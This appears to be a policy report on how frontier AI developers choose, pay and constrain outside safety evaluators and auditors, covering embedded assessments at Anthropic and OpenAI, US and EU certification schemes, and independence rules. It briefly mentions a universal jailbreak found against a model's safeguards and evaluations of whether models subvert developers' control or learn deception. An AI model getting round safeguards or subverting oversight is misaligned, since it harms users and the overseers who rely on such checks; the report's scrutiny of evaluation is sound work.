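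Evaluators have also had little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last over 20 working days. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and an evaluator can do 200 runs a day. The evaluator would have a 55% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in four days, and a 98% chance in 20 days. More time also lets evaluators find faults in their own tests.

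Public funding does not solve this problem. The AI Security Institute, which does not depend on developers' fees, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the jailbreak and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word for the fix.

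Outside evaluators' access improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators working inside the company "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

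### METR inside Anthropic

By October, six METR staff had Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes further terms. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

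Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The operational condition is hard for any embedded evaluator to meet. METR's team, for example, works on Anthropic's equipment with access that Anthropic granted. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

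Anthropic had broader rights to redact METR's November report than under the terms it announced in October. METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which allowed it to remove much of METR's evidence. The terms probably differed because METR's staff began the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced narrower categories of information it could redact. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a report on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models.

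### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms for Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any one agreement.

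| Evaluator and developer | Duration | Who pays | Scope | Special limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but used Anthropic's models free | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Apparently not public | Four agreed questions about whether models subvert their developers' control | Needs confirmation of what employees say |
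| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Apparently not public | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within which METR sets priorities, and later its monitoring | None known beyond the general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with OpenAI deciding on any extra access | Nothing about internal-only models |
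| Goodfire at OpenAI | Apparently not public | Apparently not public | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a model's release. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear Transluce's complaints about access or redactions. Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for screening, but OpenAI could also use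 its right of approval to exclude critics.

Apollo Research's team of six faces a different restriction. If an OpenAI engineer tells them that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, they cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask them to remove the evidence behind the finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the team's right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This right is a clear advance on the 2025 contracts, whose own terms were confidential.

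Neither developer appears to have published rules on ending an arrangement early. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so it could presumably withdraw METR's access. OpenAI can let a pilot expire, which would attract less attention than dismissing an evaluator. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, and it hopes to follow them with a broader assessment in early 2027. The details of that assessment are still open, so Transluce may be negotiating for it while writing its first report.

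### Payment, free computing and personal ties

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models or both. No payment depends on the results, and some assessors decline it, as Transluce and its staff have for their pilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model, and used them mostly to analyse data. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, according to its own rules.

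Free computing from a developer is a small worry if the evaluator needs it only to test that developer's models. It is more like a fee if the evaluator can use it for other research, because the evaluator would have to replace it after a falling-out with the developer. METR and Transluce are non-profits and can ask donors to cover the rest of their costs. This makes them less dependent on developers but more dependent on donors, who may themselves have stakes in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman objected.

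Goodfire's position is the most complicated of the four, because it will use its own commercial platform at OpenAI and Anthropic has invested in it. Mowshowitz cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks the pilot looks much like contract work. Such work may help make models safer, since Goodfire specialises in studying what happens inside them, but people who want an independent verdict should give more weight to the other three assessors.

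Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak could help Apollo promote Watcher, so Apollo may sometimes have a commercial interest in being strict.

Anthropic's ban on equity would not cover conflicts arising from job prospects, such as the METR assessor's talks with Anthropic, or from friendships. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from such work if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help with job offers but would do little about friendships.

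### What evaluators have published against a developer's interest

In the clearest case, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". METR had read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

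METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion even though Anthropic could have redacted non-public information from the review. This is good evidence that an evaluator that depends on a developer for access can still contradict it in public. It is weaker evidence of how METR would behave if it thought the risks were high, when the stakes for both sides would be greater.

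METR was also free to tell readers about the heavy redactions in its November assessment, though redactions are not always so heavy. For an earlier review of Anthropic's February report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of an internal review. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

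These cases cannot show how often evaluators soften or drop a finding. An evaluator that did so would probably not announce it, and under contracts like OpenAI's in 2025, it might not have been free to discuss the terms. Most of the published examples also come from METR, which is unusually well known and does not rely on fees from the companies it assesses. A small firm that needed the money might not take the same risk.

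### Do evaluators lend developers credibility?

Gyges argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that presenting it as one looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Bot Mutiny estimates that METR's autumn assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, which suggests that METR is short of staff. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and, unlike evaluators, don't depend on an invitation that can be withdrawn.

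Critics of OpenAI's pilots focus on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage the employees with the most to reveal. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop. Korbak may hold a grievance, but he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

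OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But OpenAI could have drawn on AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum had published in December 2025, and on the forum's September 2026 open letter about embedded evaluators.

The evaluators concede much of the criticism. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like" and that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. But by accepting imperfect terms, evaluators can produce findings that nobody else could obtain. Only someone who had read both versions of Anthropic's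 Risk Report could have noticed that the public one sounded more certain. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The public gains information from these arrangements, as the evaluators say, but the critics are right that developers also gain credibility. The danger is that when a developer advertises an evaluator's involvement, readers will assume the evaluator saw everything or approved of what it saw. An evaluator can reduce that danger by publishing the terms and the refusals along with its findings, as Transluce plans to do.

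### OpenAI describes a good check

OpenAI has also published advice on how outsiders should test models like its own. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's guide of 28 May 2026 says evaluations of advanced systems such as GPT-5.5 need to go beyond simple questions and answers. The advice is sound, because a model that carries out a long task may fail in ways that no single answer would reveal. But more realistic tests usually need more computing power and more help from the developer, which makes evaluators more dependent on it. A developer can also use its own guide to dismiss an unwelcome report for using the wrong method, even if the report's finding is right.

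A second document, which OpenAI published in September, covers how assessors should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes its four areas for assessment and seven principles. OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing an activity's risks. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions of the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. These checks could produce findings unfavorable to OpenAI, which suggests that it wants more than flattering reports.

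The developer writes the claims in a safety case, so if OpenAI makes no claim about a risk, an assessor who only checks claims may never examine it. Financial auditors also check a company's own statements, but accounting rules determine what those statements must include. Apollo Research also wants to organise its work around developers' claims, so developers are not the only ones who favour this approach. The value of this approach depends on whether the assessor can add its own questions.

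OpenAI's principles would also give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow this time so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a company broke its own safety rules, because publication would give attackers nothing to exploit, and the delay would let the company present the matter as settled.

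Researchers outside the companies have asked for more. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published the day before OpenAI's principles, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate disagreements. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes a way to escalate disagreements, but it is for a six-week pilot rather than continuous assessment.

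## Where governments call for outside checks, who picks the checker and sets the test?

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily, on terms the companies can allow to lapse. Governments in the US and Europe have begun to call for outside checks, which could take some of these decisions away from developers. The table compares seven schemes.

| Scheme | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who writes the criteria | What a developer gains by passing |
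|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary, 2026) | Developer | Developer | Developers | Publicity, but no legal benefit |
| California's SB 813 (failed in 2026) | Developer | Developer | A private body accredited by the state | Protection from lawsuits |
| Connecticut's pilot (state law, 2026) | Developer | Developer | Probably the private verifier, with state approval | Help in court, but not full protection |
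| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026 text) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Verifiers propose tests and the government approves them | Compliance with a legal duty |
| SAFE AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Government | Probably government | Government | Permission to use or release a model |
| EU AI Act, for some high-risk systems | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Developer | EU law, with detail from industry-drafted standards | Access to the EU market |
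| EU Code of Practice, for the most capable models | Developer | Probably the developer | Developer, within the Code's terms | An easier way to show compliance with the AI Act |

Only the draft SAFE AI Act would take the choice of checker away from developers altogether. The others differ mainly in who writes the criteria and how much a developer gains by passing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator that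 assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The last layer resembles the audit committee of an American listed company, except that the Accord does not appear to make its committee responsible for hiring the auditor.

The Accord set no dates, so the companies agreed dates with the White House on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee to review compliance. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

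A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then check its client against rules it had helped write. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as referring to "minimum internal standards", so each company will probably write its own. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards.

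Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Seven companies made similar commitments to President Biden in 2023, and PBS noted then that some of them called for third-party oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

### Auditors ask for rules on auditors

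The Accord does not specify who may carry out an outside assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could arguably satisfy the Accord by hiring a non-profit evaluator, an accounting firm or the consultancy that designed its controls.

Two audit firms objected in November. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, warned that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) asks for minimum qualifications for assessors, openness about methods, disclosure of conflicts, independent review of assessors' work, and reports that state what the assessor left out. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN published by Federal News Network, argues that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

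A-LIGN is open about its commercial interest, which the public may share. Suppose a careful audit of a developer's controls costs $2m and a superficial one costs $300,000. If readers cannot tell them apart, a superficial auditor can charge $500,000 and win the work. A rule requiring every auditor to do the necessary tests would help both the careful firm and the people who rely on its report.

The interests of audit firms and technical evaluators diverge if a rule favours a type of firm instead of a way of working. Limiting the work to accredited audit firms would bring Schellman and A-LIGN more clients, but could exclude evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which know more about how a model might get round its controls. Desai stops short of proposing such a limit. She suggests accreditation "where appropriate" and accepts that some questions need technical evaluators and others need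 assurance professionals.

Desai also calls the joint certification from the AICPA and AIUC a promising step. But she argues that a firm that helped design a developer's controls deserves scrutiny when it assesses them. Her argument also applies to AIUC, which helps clients fix gaps before it tests them. Schellman sells AIUC-1 audits, which gives it a reason to overlook this problem.

The rules Desai wants would make it easier to spot a weak audit, but the developer would still choose the auditor.

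### Private verifiers with a public licence

Other American proposals would have the government approve the checkers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a scheme in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that compete to certify developers against those outcomes. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology.

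Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version "regulatory markets". Governments would require developers to buy oversight from a private regulator, but developers could choose any licensed one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and governments would hold them accountable for the results.

The policy analyst Dean Ball calls his version "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into a model law. Fathom describes certification as voluntary and hopes it will help the safest systems succeed. But Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* acknowledges that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in, and that only government can set a minimum for everyone.

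AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their IVO, and would rather they had to buy liability insurance. The reward for passing makes this conflict of interest worse. Suppose a certificate saves a developer $30m in expected legal costs, and an IVO charges $2m. If a strict IVO has a 30% chance of refusing the certificate and a lenient one has a 5% chance, choosing the strict IVO costs the developer an extra $7.5m on average (25% of $30m). The developer would therefore prefer the lenient IVO even if the strict one were free. The difference is smaller if the developer can fix the fault and try again. But a voluntary scheme must offer a reward large enough to attract developers, and a larger reward makes leniency more valuable to them. Rules that relied on credit ratings gave bond issuers a similar reason to want a good grade whether or not investors believed it.

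California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, offered developers the largest reward. A developer that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general would have been shielded from tort liability (the legal duty to compensate people it harms). If a lenient organisation had certified a dangerous product, people injured by it might have lost their claim to compensation. The bill failed in the 2026 session, though AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return.

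Connecticut passed a milder version in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification will help a company in court, but the company could still be found liable for carelessness. The limit of five makes the IVOs easier to supervise, but it may not stop them from competing to be lenient. In the Chilean study of car inspections, leniency rose most where a second firm ended a monopoly.

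### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of verifiers

The most detailed American rules on verifiers are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July. It has two outside checks. According to Policy Gradients, an IVO would assess whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, and a third-party auditor would certify that the developer follows it. If a framework required testing whether each model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would confirm that the tests took place and the IVO would judge whether they were good enough.

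The annual audit would apply to developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years. An IVO's assessment would be compulsory only for developers with over $5bn in revenue and $10bn in AI spending, which would be a handful of companies.

An official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Each applicant would propose its own tests and methods, and the official would have to find every part of the plan adequate. IVOs would report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leadership for independence. This is a stronger safeguard than anything in the Accord, because the official would see the method before a developer could choose it. But the official might approve several methods, which would give developers a reason to pick the easiest.

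The bill requires an IVO to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", although the IVO would probably earn most of its assessment income from a few AI companies. The separate rule for auditors shows how the sponsors may reconcile independence with this income. It bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, such as shares, but lets the developer pay the auditor.

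An IVO would lose its licence if it misled the government, departed from its plan or stopped being independent. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. It could also lead them to report too many, because listing every possible weakness would protect an IVO's licence better than listing only the important ones.

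In the earlier model, losing a licence makes *L* large because the IVO loses all its clients at once. But with so few developers to serve, an IVO may have only three clients. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing a client by 40 percentage points, and the three clients are equally valuable, the IVO profits from leniency whenever the chance of exposure is below about 13%. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if this left developers with only one or two IVOs.

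The safety standard is also open to interpretation, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Protection counts as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO that relies on a developer's generous forecast of the benefits can accept more risk.

Some of the bill's supporters helped to develop the idea or promote auditing. Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard without writing the test methods into law. In Capitol Releases, the policy director of AVERI, which works to develop frontier AI auditing, welcomes the "strong auditing provisions". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom colleague, calls an IVO's work an independent "crash test" of the products. That overstates the July text, which defines an assessment as a review of a developer's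 framework, governance and risk management. An IVO could include product tests in its plan, and the risk of losing its licence would give it a reason to.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in force. The July bill, by contrast, would have overridden new state duties on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50.

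### Government evaluators inside the companies

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of two other proposals that appeared in early December, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but would still use IVOs to examine the model. Whether a company may sell its main product could then depend partly on a private verifier's finding, which would give developers even more reason to seek a lenient verifier.

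The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The government would set the safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Testing before internal use would address a gap in Transluce's pilot with OpenAI, in which Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

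The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. SB 813 would have rewarded a pass with protection from lawsuits, so a developer could have benefited from an inaccurate pass. Developers that remain liable after a pass have more reason to want the test to find faults.

A developer could not dismiss these evaluators or cut off their fees. The emissions studies suggest this matters, since Californian officials with no customers to please were stricter than private garages. But public evaluators can have conflicts too. Some may hope for a job at the company they inspect, and others may fear displeasing an administration that wants the industry to grow. When announcing the Accord, Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, and an evaluator working for a government with that view might find it hard to block a release.

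The government would also have to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. One of its three House sponsors is a Republican, but Trump opposed federal AI legislation when he signed the Accord.

### Europe's approved certifiers

The EU has used private certifiers for decades to check products such as medical devices and lifts before sale. The EU calls them notified bodies because national governments assess them and notify the European Commission of those they approve. The AI Act extends this system to some AI. SortWell would probably count as a medical device in the EU, so its developer would need a notified body to check it, and could choose any body approved for such software.

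The AI Act has stricter rules on independence than any of the American schemes. A notified body must be independent of the developer, of its competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the product. It may not offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. A developer applying for certification must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. These rules make it hard for a developer to collect several assessments and publish the best, though it can still look for a lenient certifier before it applies.

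Notified bodies also have legal rights to information that METR and Apollo Research have to negotiate for. They can see the data a developer used for training and testing, run their own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, examine the model itself.

Most high-risk AI systems, however, will never be assessed by a notified body. The developer of a system that screens job applicants, for example, can assess its own compliance. The developer of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, can do the same if it fully applies standards the Commission has approved. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. The committee that writes such a standard therefore influences whether an outside check takes place and what it covers.

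The same Act requires notified bodies either to take part in European standards organisations, directly or through representatives, or to keep up to date with the standards in some other way. EU law encourages certifiers to help write the criteria for the checks they sell. Notified bodies have a commercial reason to oppose a standard that lets developers do without them.

Delays to the standards have also delayed the checks. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Medical devices still need certification under older law.

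The most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. In addition to internal tests, the Code calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search.

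The developer initially judges whether an applicant has the necessary expertise and security, so it could reject a demanding evaluator for reasons that look technical. But the Commission, which supervises these developers, can evaluate a model itself under the AI Act or appoint independent experts to do so.

### What happened with PIP's breast implants

The best-known failure of the notified-body system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. PIP chose and paid a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, whose approval allowed it to sell the implants throughout the EU. For years PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world received its implants.

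TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests of the implants or examined the company's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when they visited the factory after reports that the implants ruptured unusually often.

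The PIP case is weak evidence that payment makes certifiers lenient, because TÜV Rheinland was a large firm with many other clients and maintained that PIP had deceived it too. The case is better evidence that a certifier can miss a serious fault while doing roughly what the rules require. TÜV Rheinland's main task was to assess PIP's design documents and quality system, which is closer to certifying a company against ISO/IEC 42001 than to measuring SortWell's miss rate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, which they were less likely to find if they looked less closely.

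The financial consequences were slow, and a certifier deciding how carefully to check could not have predicted them. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, but a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

Another case in the same industry provided evidence of shopping for a lenient certifier. In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant, whose design resembled one already withdrawn as dangerous. They approached several notified bodies and found one willing to approve it.

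The EU then tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. National and Commission experts jointly assess the notified bodies. There were too few notified bodies to recheck every device under the stricter rules in time, so in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to avoid shortages of devices.

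The AI Act adopts only part of this reform. It requires notified bodies to audit developers periodically and allows them to retest products, but does not explicitly require surprise visits. A surprise visit might reveal that nobody at a surgery rereads SortWell's "routine" messages at weekends. It would be less useful for checking the software, which a developer can change without leaving physical evidence.

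## Can independence rules, accreditation and an overseer of auditors solve the problem?

The EU tightened its rules for medical-device certifiers after the PIP scandal, but it still lets manufacturers choose and pay them. Many proposals for AI assurance would similarly let developers keep paying their auditors, while limiting other ties between them and having an overseer inspect the auditors' work.

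Some AI laws already contain independence rules. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit. As Langenbucher explains, the auditor must have had no part in building or running the tool, must not work for the employer or the developer, and must have no financial interest in either. But the auditor needs no licence or other credential, so the rule does not exclude independent auditors who are incompetent.

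### Seven limits on a checker's ties

The table lists seven rules under which the developer would still pay. The letters come from the earlier model, in which leniency is profitable if *aV*, the expected loss from upsetting a client, is greater than *pL*, the expected cost of exposure.

| Rule | What it addresses | How people could get round it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose ties | Helps readers and critics spot bias (raises *p*) | Answer narrow questions truthfully but unhelpfully | Some loss of staff privacy |
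| Fees unrelated to results | Stops a developer from buying a pass directly | Reward a good report with the next contract | Almost none |
| Cap on revenue from one client | Keeps *V* small relative to *L* | Split bills, adjust the accounts or pay in kind | Shuts out small specialists |
| No consulting for the same client | Lowers *V* and stops firms from checking their own work | Send the consulting to a friendly firm that returns the favour | Loses useful advice |
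| Cooling-off periods | Weakens the hope of a job at the developer | Make an informal promise for later | Shrinks a small pool of experts |
| Standard contracts | Stops developers from shopping for the weakest terms | Choose the gentlest checker among those with the same terms | Fits unusual tests badly |
| Limits on equity | Removes a personal stake in the developer's success | Let relatives hold the shares | Excludes former employees who cannot sell |

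None of these rules stops a developer from hiring someone else next time.

The scope of the ban on consulting depends on what counts as advice. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. An IVO could still describe a fault and the evidence needed to show that the developer had fixed it. This is a sensible line. SortWell's tester could report that the product misses urgent messages in a second language and ask for a retest on new messages, but it could not charge for retraining the software. AIUC would have to stop either preparing clients or testing them.

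Shares in a client can matter more to a salaried evaluator than the client's fees. If a bad report cut a developer's value by 3%, an evaluator with $1m of its shares would lose $30,000, while losing the client might cost the evaluator nothing personally. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but let others on the team hold them if they disclosed it. They fear that a complete ban would exclude too many experts. Kalkar and colleagues favour a stricter rule that would require anyone who holds such shares, or whose immediate family does, to withdraw.

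Cooling-off periods also reduce the supply of experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They suggest that a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. A firm could abuse this by appointing a nominal independent leader while the subcontractor did the real work. Making leaders sign the findings personally would discourage this, because they would have to answer for work they had not done.

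Standard contracts would probably help because developers could no longer shop for a tester that accepts weaker terms. If every tester insisted on choosing its own messages and publishing its results, SortWell's developer could not hire one willing to give up those rights, but it could still pick the tester known for being the most lenient.

### What readers would learn from an audit card

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover the same six topics: who did the work, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the result. If the card also had to list every tester the developer had approached, a surgery considering SortWell could spot opinion shopping.

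Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each topic. The topic that included selection and payment had the lowest average, at 0.15. Only three reports scored a point, and developers had written all three. The seven by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored 0. AEF-1 did not exist then, and several evaluators now publish much more about their funding. The scores measure disclosure, so a report could earn full marks if it stated that nobody had reviewed it.

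Cards would cost little and would give critics something to check. But a reader who learns that SortWell's developer paid the tester still does not know how much to discount the result. Staufer and colleagues would also let auditors anonymise details of their backgrounds, which would protect staff but prevent outsiders from finding an undisclosed former job.

Langenbucher would go further and require AI assurance firms to publish their general testing methods, along with a short certificate or score for each client. Rivals could then criticise a weak method, and customers could see what a certificate covers. Firms would lose some trade secrets, and everyone might settle on a method before it is mature. Langenbucher accepts these drawbacks because outsiders otherwise have little chance of noticing a bad check. A firm could also publish its method without publishing the test itself. For example,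 SortWell's tester could explain how it selects messages without revealing them.

### A revenue cap with only five clients

American rules bar a credit rating agency from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous year. The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA, sets a looser threshold of 15% of a firm's fees for listed companies and similar clients in its *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021).

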